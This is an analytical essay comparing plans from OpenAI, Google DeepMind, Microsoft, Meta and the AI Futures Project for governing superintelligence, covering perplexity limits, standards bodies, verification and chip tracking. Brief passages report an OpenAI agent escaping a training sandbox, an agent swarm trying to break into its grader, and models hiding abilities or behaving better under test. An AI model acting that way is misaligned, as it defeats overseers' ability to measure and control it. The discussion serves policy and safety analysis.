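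There has to be a way to test whether the first step is complete. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* warns that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, so a good record with today's models isn't enough. The test has to work on systems whose answers people can no longer judge, and outsiders have to be able to repeat it, since the developer will be eager to move on.

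Rivals also have to wait. While the first company is checking its superintelligence, it holds the concentrated power that Altman wants to avoid. If the checks take a long time, a less careful company may catch up and skip them. If a thief copies the model, the waiting period ends at once. So the leader needs strong security, its rivals need to be under the same limits, and someone outside the company has to restrain how it uses the system in the meantime.

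Individual users could also misuse an AI that is aligned with what people collectively want. Altman would give users a lot of freedom, and among billions of them a few will want to make a pathogen. *Our principles* calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen and for using AI to secure important software. Those defences have to be in place before the public gets a model that could otherwise cause the harm. The public also has to decide the "broad bounds" within which users are free. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said in 2023 that the company didn't yet know how to design a democratic mechanism for this. Altman's 2026 principles again call for democratic decisions but don't describe a mechanism.

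The last requirement is enough electricity. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours in 2025. If 8.2 billion people each had an assistant that did the work of 1,000 such queries a day, the assistants would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 3% of the world's electricity. At 10,000 queries a day, which may be closer to what an agent working all day would need, they would use about a third of the world's electricity. More efficient chips and models would reduce these figures, and harder tasks would raise them.

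If the goal is wide access by the end of 2035 and the power stations and data centres take five years to build, construction would have to start by the end of 2030, around the time Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence. Investors would probably have to commit the money before anyone knew whether alignment was solved, and once the data centres were built, their owners would have a strong reason to declare it solved.

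OpenAI doesn't follow the two steps in strict order. It releases each model widely long before anyone has solved alignment in general, and Altman regards this gradual release as one of the company's most important discoveries. This practice can fit the two-step plan if developers repeat the steps for each model, making it safe enough, releasing it and learning from its use before moving on to the next. But then nobody ever obtains the robust guarantee. Developers have only evidence that the safeguards are good enough for each level, so the vision needs a rule for when to stop moving to the next one.

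### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want frontier companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards.

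The proposal changes the 2025 plan, in which abundance depended on solving alignment. Altman and Brockman now argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Even if a system is aligned, people who can't follow its reasons can't really supervise it and would have to trust it instead.

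Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where this threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. In September, by OpenAI's account, an agent got out of a training sandbox, and the company stopped training and testing its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

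The comparison with people needs to specify whether they have AI help, because a person with a strong AI assistant can do far more than a person without one. If the limit is based on assisted people, every new model raises their ability and so loosens the limit on the next model. If it is based on people working alone, the limit will hardly move, because unaided human ability changes slowly.

### Perplexity, the suggested yardstick

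To agree on a limit, companies need a number, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a passage probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of its inverse, 64, which is 4. The model is therefore as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token 50% would have a perplexity of 2. For *n* tokens, the perplexity is the *n*th root of the inverse of the product.

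Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures the loss on its internal source code. The table converts the published scores back into the probability that a model typically gave the correct token. The last column shows AECI, a capability index where higher is better, for the models that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used as examples in his reply.

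| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| The model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | – |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | – |

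Pachocki defends perplexity as the measure by arguing that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and later methods mainly harness it. A perplexity limit would also stay equally strict as training becomes more efficient. A fixed compute limit, by contrast, allows stronger models every year, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer chips.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own curve, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit. The clearest, visible in the table, is that a model's loss does not determine its index score. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1's index is 15.5 points higher because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a much lower index.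 Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses while their index rose from 130 to 140.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's other objections, which are about how companies would respond to a limit. Companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous route. A model that learns from rewards may learn to get them in ways its developers never wanted, and OpenAI's swarm of agents did try to break into the program that was grading it.

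OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time, including its first reasoning models. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, and so does Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit in advance.

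Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, two years under a limit would produce roughly one year of normal progress, or 8 to 18 months across the interval. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to the leading companies, and says a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, because companies under one would work harder on everything else.

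Perplexity is therefore better as one warning sign among several than as the limit itself. It is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because even early language models beat people at guessing the next token. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies disagree less than this suggests, since Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", and OpenAI's first threshold already depends on monitoring. But companies measure loss with their own code on their own data, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. A common limit based on loss would need a shared set of texts that no company has trained on, probably held by an outside body.

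### An automated researcher under a limit

OpenAI wants to automate AI research and to limit how capable AI becomes. Altman and Pachocki connect these goals by arguing that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. But the same system can also design its own successor. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that safety had to progress faster relative to capability, and an automated researcher that speeds up both equally doesn't achieve that.

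OpenAI has reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so a first limit that comes before those abilities has to lie between 0.70 and 0.76. The score has fallen by 0.15 since GPT-4, mostly in 2026, and at roughly that pace OpenAI would reach 0.70 in 2027. Companies would have to agree on the limit before then, and before the March 2028 date for automated research.

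A limit on perplexity wouldn't necessarily prevent the automated researcher, because OpenAI could improve one through reinforcement learning without lowering its perplexity. The company could then keep to the limit while AI systems continued to make their successors more capable. The two goals fit together better if the limit also covers what the automated researchers do. A company could hold its strongest model at the threshold and assign its AI researchers to alignment and monitoring until outsiders agreed that the safeguards were adequate. That would raise the ratio OpenAI cared about in 2023. It would also mean missing the date if the safeguards weren't ready, and OpenAI hasn't said which it would put first. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, so Pachocki, at least, doesn't seem to regard the date as fixed.

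### Wide access and concentrated ownership

In *Our principles*, Altman says he wants a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way, rather than one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence. He explains OpenAI's enormous purchases of compute as a means to that future, since they make AI cheap enough for everyone. But the purchases also make OpenAI one of the few companies that own the machines. Such a company sets the terms on which customers can use a personal AGI. It can raise the price, weaken the model, close an account or keep a stronger model for itself.

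OpenAI often compares AI to electricity, and in 2025 it predicted that access to AI would become a basic utility "on par with electricity, clean water, or food". Households benefit from electricity without owning power stations, but in many countries regulators oversee what network companies charge and require them to connect customers. OpenAI's texts don't propose similar duties for AI companies. Models that people can download and run themselves would spread control more widely, but nobody could withdraw them if they turned out to be dangerous.

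The company's structure once provided part of the answer. In 2023 OpenAI said that a nonprofit governed it and could override its commercial interests, even cancelling its obligations to shareholders if safety required it. It also capped shareholders' returns, to share the benefits and to remove the temptation to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the business's board and received about 26% of the shares.

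Whether the cap or the nonprofit's 26% stake gives the public more depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors' capped claims totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit received everything beyond that. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from the stake. If it were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake. The cap is better for the public above about $1.35 trillion. The real sums will differ, because new share sales can dilute the stake and the foundation also holds a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. But OpenAI gave up an arrangement that would have given the public more if superintelligence creates the enormous wealth OpenAI predicts.

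The 2023 text also suggested that leading developers might one day have to limit the growth of compute used to create new models. The 2026 proposal would limit perplexity instead, which lets OpenAI keep buying compute as fast as it can. The change is defensible because much of that compute serves users and efficient training weakens any compute limit, but it also suits OpenAI, which has spent heavily on data centres.

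| Milestone | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies agree on evolving limits, with proof of safeguards at each threshold | Before each step up; no dates | Stated |
| AI does a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | March 2028, as a belief | Stated |
| An international organisation can coordinate a slowdown | No date | Stated |
| Developers solve alignment | Before superintelligence becomes cheap and widely available | Stated |
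| Everyone on Earth has a personal AGI | No date | Stated |
| The first limit takes effect | In 2027, before log-perplexity reaches 0.70 | Inferred |
| Outsiders can test alignment in systems that people cannot judge | Between Altman's two steps | Inferred |
| Defences against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks work | Before wide access to models that could enable them | Inferred |
| Construction of power and data centres for worldwide use begins | End of 2030, for wide access by the end of 2035 | Inferred |
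| A number for the first limit, someone to check it and a penalty for breaking it | Before the first limit takes effect | Missing |
| A democratic way to set the bounds on AI's use | Before wide access | Missing |
| Duties that stop the owners of compute from controlling everyone else's access | Before people depend on a personal AGI | Missing |

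## Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta: three other company visions

OpenAI wants to give everyone superintelligence, under limits that its competitors also accept. Leaders at three competitors have described their hopes more briefly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects much the same abundance as Altman and Amodei. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wants systems that people keep within bounds permanently, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants each person to direct their own system.

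### Hassabis on abundance, disease and the date

Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else", as McDowell (2026) reported from a conversation at Stanford. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that AGI is "probably only a few short years away". He uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, a stricter definition than AI that can do most cognitive work, so his forecast is bolder than it looks.

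Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, hopes that AGI will speed up drug discovery, produce clean energy and new materials, and perhaps bring an era when resources no longer limit progress. In April 2025 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the end of all disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported his claim that people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030.

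Hassabis's target date for curing disease is even tighter than Amodei's. Under the same assumptions about trials and supply, candidate drugs for every disease would have to enter the present regulatory pipeline by mid-2027 for cures to be widely available by the end of 2035. Faster trials would help, but Hassabis's essay includes no proposal for speeding them up.

His forecast for the economy is "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", which could be read in at least two ways. Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled output per person in a century. Ten times that gain in ten years would make output 11 times as large, which takes growth of 27% a year. But if "10x" means ten doublings in ten years, output would grow 100% a year and end up about 1,000 times as large. A government planning its power grid or pensions would need to know which he means.

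### A standards body before AGI

Hassabis is more specific about the next few years. He thinks companies are developing the technology faster than their understanding of it is growing, and he wants the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. His model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would pay most of the costs, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

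The body would set benchmark thresholds, and any model that reached them would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

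Benchmarks are a better threshold than compute in one way, because they catch small models that are unusually capable. But Hassabis wants to update the thresholds as AI improves and to exempt models below the frontier. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a 2027 system that could help someone make a pathogen might escape review in 2029, when it would be cheaper and easier to copy. Thresholds for dangerous abilities therefore need to stay fixed until defences improve.

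A bigger weakness is that reviewers would receive a model only 30 days before its release. Hassabis worries about losing control of systems that improve themselves, but a company could use such a system internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Reviewers would miss this internal use, which Amodei's embedded evaluators would see. Hassabis's proposed slowdown could cover internal use because it applies to development, but he doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

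He gives no date for the switch to mandatory review either. If "a few short years" means AGI at the end of 2029, and legislators need a year to pass the rule and companies another year to prepare for it, the voluntary reviews must be shown to work by the end of 2027. That leaves about a year to set up the body, hire its staff and try out its tests.

### What the DeepMind Institute has published

Hassabis first published the framework on X, and it reappeared among the launch essays of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for writing about AGI. Curi (2026) reported the launch in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* on 16 September 2026. Hassabis directs the institute with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. A disclaimer on the institute's website says the essays reflect their authors' ideas and aren't Google's official view. The disclaimer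 also covers the framework, but the framework is still a reasonable guide to what Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chair, wants.

The three directors wrote in their launch essay that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expected those gaps to close soon. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, adds that Legg thought it too early to say AGI had arrived. Legg also called Amodei's proposal to slow frontier releases "worth considering", without committing to it.

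Two Google DeepMind employees, Jacobs and Imas (2026), take up the question of income, which Hassabis leaves open. Their *Economic Policy for AGI* evaluates eleven policies by how they would affect people's welfare and democratic power, how well they would hold up in different futures, and how feasible they are. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 policies in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy.

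Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the state instead of paying tax. Suppose the state guarantees $15,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 then gets another $10,000, and payments stop at earnings of $30,000. This suits an uncertain future because payments rise automatically when wages fall. But if all of America's roughly 270 million adults lost their earnings, the guarantee would cost about $4 trillion a year, or around an eighth of the country's present output, and the state would lose its revenue from taxes on wages. It would then have to tax capital or AI companies, as Amodei suggests. The paper's ranking comes from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which can compare many policies quickly but can't substitute for trials involving real households.

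A government also has to know when to start its payments. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economy will change when AI agents become good at working together, as well as at individual tasks. A firm normally stops growing when organising more work internally costs more than buying it from others. Agents that coordinate at low cost could remove that limit, and firms might become far larger than any today. In a note on the essay, Imas adds that the effects will probably appear in wages before employment or market structure. If so, a government that waits for unemployment to rise will start its payments too late. Falling wages in occupations where AI agents already work would be a better trigger.

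The essay that deals most directly with the end state is *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), by Stephen Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge. He writes as an outsider, and the essay doesn't describe Google's plans. Cave argues that averting catastrophe isn't enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He takes the turmoil of the twentieth century as a warning and proposes a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope", in which AGI helps to establish the conditions for human flourishing.

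A planner working backwards from "conditions" such as health, income and political freedom can set milestones for them without deciding how people should live once those conditions are met. A humble planner might also make it a milestone that people can still change course after they discover a mistake. This makes Cave's utopianism more cautious than the kind the philosopher William MacAskill rejects, which aims directly at one ideal society, but it also rules out fewer futures. Almost every author discussed here could accept an end state of health, income and freedom, including those who disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

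### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence. He published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025, days after a new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. He wants AI that solves particular problems, usually works in one domain, has limited autonomy and always remains subordinate to people. His examples are a companion that helps people learn and work, expert medical diagnosis, and cheap clean energy, which he expects before 2040. He told Reuters he could see a way to medical superintelligence within two or three years, which would mean by late 2028.

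He argues for limits on the grounds that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people would control a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He therefore wants the benefits without building that kind of system. His position is close to that of people who want AI built only as a tool, except that he still wants it to perform far better than the best humans within each field.

Microsoft's main evidence is a diagnostic system it described in June 2025. Researchers gave it 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It could ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis, and at its best setting it was right in 85.5% of cases. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 20%, though they worked without colleagues, reference books or internet searches. The result shows that a system can be extremely good at one hard task, but not that the system is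 domain-specific in the sense Suleyman needs. Although the product was narrow, the researchers built it by coordinating general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3, that could also write code or discuss chemistry.

### How anyone could check that a system is bounded

"Bounded" can refer to a system's capabilities, what it may do without approval, or what resources it can use. Microsoft would have to say which limits it means and publish them in a form an outsider could test, such as "this system can't send data outside the hospital" or "this system can't change its own weights".

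Limits on knowledge are the hardest to verify. A tester can show that a medical model can design a pathogen by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester asked badly or that the model hid what it could do. Further training might also bring out a dormant ability. Nor is a narrow system necessarily safe, since one confined to biology may be more dangerous than a general system of modest ability.

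Clean test results give less assurance than people might expect. If testers make *n* independent attempts to push a system past a limit and all fail, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 failed attempts, that is one breach in 1,000 requests. A service that handles a million requests a day could then break the limit up to 1,000 times a day, and testers would need three million failed attempts to lower that upper bound to one. Even these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

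Limits on actions and resources are easier to check because engineers can enforce them outside the model. A diagnostic system without an internet connection can't copy itself to another company's servers, however capable it is, and an inspector can confirm that it's offline without understanding the model. So the most credible version of "bounded" would be a list of permissions that other software and hardware enforce, and that outside inspectors try to get around.

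Such a list still wouldn't show that the system is subordinate. Doctors could have the final say on every diagnosis, but if the system is right 85% of the time and they are right 20% of the time, a doctor who regularly overrules it will harm patients, so sensible doctors would learn to approve whatever it recommends. For the final say to give them real control, they would need reasons they can check, such as a test result that distinguishes the proposed disease from its nearest alternative.

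Suleyman wants containment to continue indefinitely, so Microsoft would have to repeat all these checks for every new model, including models that AI helped to design. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that the company would stop developing a system that might run away from people. Nobody can hold Microsoft to this promise, or Anthropic to its similar one, without a test for when a system has become that dangerous.

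### Meta's personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from July 2025, proposes putting the power of superintelligence in the hands of individuals. Each person would have a system that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasts this with companies that he says would direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving everyone to live on handouts. He thinks events in the rest of the decade will determine which of these futures comes about.

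His later statements have mostly been about products. In January 2026 he told investors that he looked forward to advancing personal superintelligence that year, and he emphasised AI that understands a person's history, interests and relationships. He had hired Alexandr Wang in 2025 to lead the work, and Wang released the first model from it, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

Reaching everyone would be hard for a service that depends on expensive glasses and a constant connection. About 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of the world, were still offline in 2025. People who are online would still need a version they could afford. Meta could fund one with advertising, as it does its social networks, but it would then earn money by influencing the people the assistant is supposed to serve. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see. A personal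 superintelligence would need a duty of loyalty to its user, and someone other than Meta would have to enforce it.

Misuse is harder to prevent when billions of people each direct a very capable system. If three billion people have one and one in a million of them wants to cause mass harm, there are 3,000 such people. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts would let about three of them through if each tried once, and about 30 if each made ten independent attempts. Meta would therefore need to notice repeated attempts and close accounts, and society would need defences against the attacks that still got through.

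None of that monitoring works on a model that people run on their own machines. Zuckerberg used to argue strongly for publishing model weights, but he wrote in his letter that Meta will have to be careful about what it releases. The company kept the weights of Muse Spark private, though it hoped to open later versions. A few months before Wang joined Meta, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and they argued for keeping the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists. But private weights would leave Meta, like OpenAI, in control of everyone's personal system.

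Zuckerberg's letter doesn't address conflicts between users, which would arise every day. A tenant's assistant and a landlord's assistant will negotiate for different rents. One person's glasses will record another person who objects. An assistant that serves only its user might deceive or manipulate other people when that helps the user. If it also has to respect other people, somebody must decide how much, and the user no longer fully directs it. Courts and legislatures already settle many such conflicts between people. Their rules would have to cover what an assistant may conceal, when its promises bind its user, and who pays for the harm it does.

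### How much independence the AI should have

Of the three, Hassabis accepts the most independence for AI. He expects systems to become increasingly autonomous and asks for safeguards and readable reasoning, but he sets no upper limit on autonomy. His colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for readable reasoning in another of the institute's essays because people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Suleyman wants a permanent limit on autonomy. Zuckerberg is mainly concerned with whose goals the system serves, which leaves open how independent it should be, since a system can serve one person's goals faithfully while doing nearly everything without asking for approval.

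In all three visions, AI will become more independent because that is more convenient for users. If an assistant takes 500 actions a day and its user spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take 83 minutes. Most people would soon let it act alone except when the stakes are high. Whoever decides which actions count as high-stakes will control much of the assistant's independence. In Hassabis's plan, the standards body could make that decision. Suleyman and Zuckerberg don't name anyone outside their companies to make it.

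Groups of agents are a particular problem for Suleyman. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. If that is right, a company could connect a hundred specialists, each within its own bounds, and end up with the general system that Suleyman wants to avoid. His limits would have to apply to the whole group, including how its members exchange information and assign one another work.

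| Company | Milestone | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A US standards body reviews frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release | No date | Stated |
| Google DeepMind | Models must pass the review to enter the American market | Once the tests prove reliable | Stated |
| Google DeepMind | AGI exists | In "a few short years" | Stated |
| Google DeepMind | Voluntary reviews show that the tests work | End of 2027, if AGI arrives at the end of 2029 | Inferred |
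| Google DeepMind | A trigger for a coordinated slowdown, and someone to decide on it | Before AI systems largely improve themselves | Missing |
| Microsoft | Medical superintelligence | By late 2028 | Stated |
| Microsoft | Cheap, abundant clean energy | Before 2040 | Stated |
| Microsoft | Outsiders test published limits that other software and hardware enforce | Before hospitals rely on the system | Inferred |
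| Microsoft | Limits cover groups of connected systems | Before specialised systems work together | Inferred |
| Microsoft | A test for when a system might escape control | Before AI helps to design its successors | Missing |
| Meta | Everyone has a personal superintelligence | No date; the 2020s are decisive | Stated |
| Meta | The 2.2 billion people offline get a connection and an affordable version | Before access is universal | Inferred |
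| Meta | Defences work against attacks that get past the safeguards | Before wide access | Inferred |
| Meta | Rules for conflicts between users, and an enforceable duty of loyalty | Before assistants act without asking | Missing |

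## AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year plan for reaching superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, has written a plan that dates nearly every step towards the future it wants, while Hassabis, Suleyman and Zuckerberg date few of theirs. In Plan A, a scenario from July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. *AI 2040*, the post that announced the plan, puts superintelligence at 2030 without the deal and 2040 with it.

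### A recommendation written as a story

The group became known for AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends either in human extinction or in a tiny group holding power permanently. In Plan A, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, and his co-authors recommend a course of action rather than predict one. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as a stress test of the claim that if superintelligence is close, governing it requires a treaty on compute, and companies' voluntary promises won't be enough.

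The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that Plan A assumes the American government makes only good choices, while everybody else follows their own interests and cheats the Americans when it benefits them. The scenario therefore tests the policy against hostile foreign governments but not against bad decisions by the American government.

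*Additional research for Plan A*, the team's list of open questions, explains why they wrote the plan as a story. Most rival plans are abstract enough to fit many futures, which hides their downsides, and a plan that nobody has worked through even once is more likely to contain a contradiction. For example, a slowdown that lets companies keep buying chips has a danger that is easy to miss. If the slowdown collapses in its fifth year, companies can use all the new chips in a much faster race. One of Plan A's four principles is meant to deal with this problem.

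Each event added to a story makes it more vivid but also less likely to come true as written. Kokotajlo accepts this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He expects governments to muddle through at best, and compares the scenario to a war plan, which armies never follow exactly but which leaves them better prepared.

### From the 2028 election to the handover

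In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026. AI agents disrupt some professions but still need people to manage them, and the AI companies grow richer. By the 2028 election, AI is the issue voters discuss most. The new president decides that America can't slow down alone without losing its lead, and around 2029 proposes joint rules to China. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

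hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, gives the order of the next steps. Both countries declare their compute. All training of new models then stops while negotiators spend a long time on permanent rules. The deal also needs equipment that can monitor what happens inside a data centre. Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one to two years, so an agreement in 2029 means working verification in 2030 or 2031, or a little sooner if someone pays for the work in advance.

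Training resumes in the early 2030s. American and Chinese companies still build the models, but under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time and at the same rate. Other countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising once AI matches the best human experts in basically every profession. Secure data centres and constant monitoring, much of it by other AI systems, keep these models contained. The governments put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. If they can't, the pause continues.

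Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses orders if a leader attempts a coup or a senseless launch. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems need until 2100 to be sure of the next step, they should have that long, so 2040 is one of the plan's less firm dates. The handover is more troubling. If the alignment tests turned out to be wrong, people could hardly undo it, because they would have to take the missiles back from the AI that controls them.

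The deal in the scenario follows the election of a president in November 2028, who takes office in January 2029. That is probably too late to prevent the full automation of AI research, as the deal is supposed to do, because Kokotajlo's median estimate for that event, as of July 2026, was the end of 2028. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before AI can automate coding, and *Additional research for Plan A* warns that secret projects become much more worrying if it begins later. The election suits the story, but nobody who wants this outcome should wait for it. The team would pitch the plan to the Trump administration as well as to its successor.

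### Finding the chips

Kokotajlo sums up the deal in four principles, roughly in order of importance: buy time by banning rapid recursive self-improvement, publish the research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the deal reversible. All four require each government to know where the other's chips are.

New AI chips are easier to track than existing ones because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors at the factories would check that every chip goes to a licensed customer. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would help trace the rest. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other can inspect. Some readers called this a global panopticon. Alexander responds to that objection in Astral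 Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The rules would cover large data centres but not laptops.

Alexander writes that under Plan A the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The 80,000 Hours interview gives a figure of about 99%, but that is the share of useful AI compute that sits in large data centres. The scenario's own supplement, which a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% of chips left untraced in Alexander's figure is close to the top of that range.

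The scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, a standard AI chip, at the start of 2029, so even 1% would be about 2 million. In the branch where China hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station, that project has about 500,000. The open projects use around 100 million for research, or 200 times as many. Kokotajlo argues that if the hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open ones could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear the present race even more.

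That is a good argument for a deal, but a weaker one for the deal's safety, because the deal would limit the open projects while the hidden one went as fast as it could. The plan's safety depends on the team's estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade. That estimate also limits how long the slowdown can safely last. A decade from 2029 ends in about 2039, which is one reason "AI 2040: Plan A" doesn't simply recommend waiting longer.

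Chip smuggling is a more immediate problem. If Chinese companies have smuggled in chips that their own government can't locate, the government can't prove it is complying, even if it wants to. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce America's export controls properly or repeal them. Amodei wants tighter controls, so the two could agree on enforcement. But Kokotajlo also thinks the controls have probably made cooperation with China less likely.

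### Publishing the research

"Total research transparency" means the logs of every training data centre go online for anyone to read, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private. So do the model weights, because terrorists who had them could remove a model's safeguards.

Kokotajlo prefers publication to monthly visits from government auditors, because a company could do a lot between visits and might fool an auditor who isn't an expert. Rival companies have the necessary expertise and every reason to complain. Publication would also let outsiders see which values a company trains into its models, and it would help less advanced companies catch up. Plan A shares OpenAI's aim of spreading power widely, but pursues it by publishing training methods instead of selling access to models.

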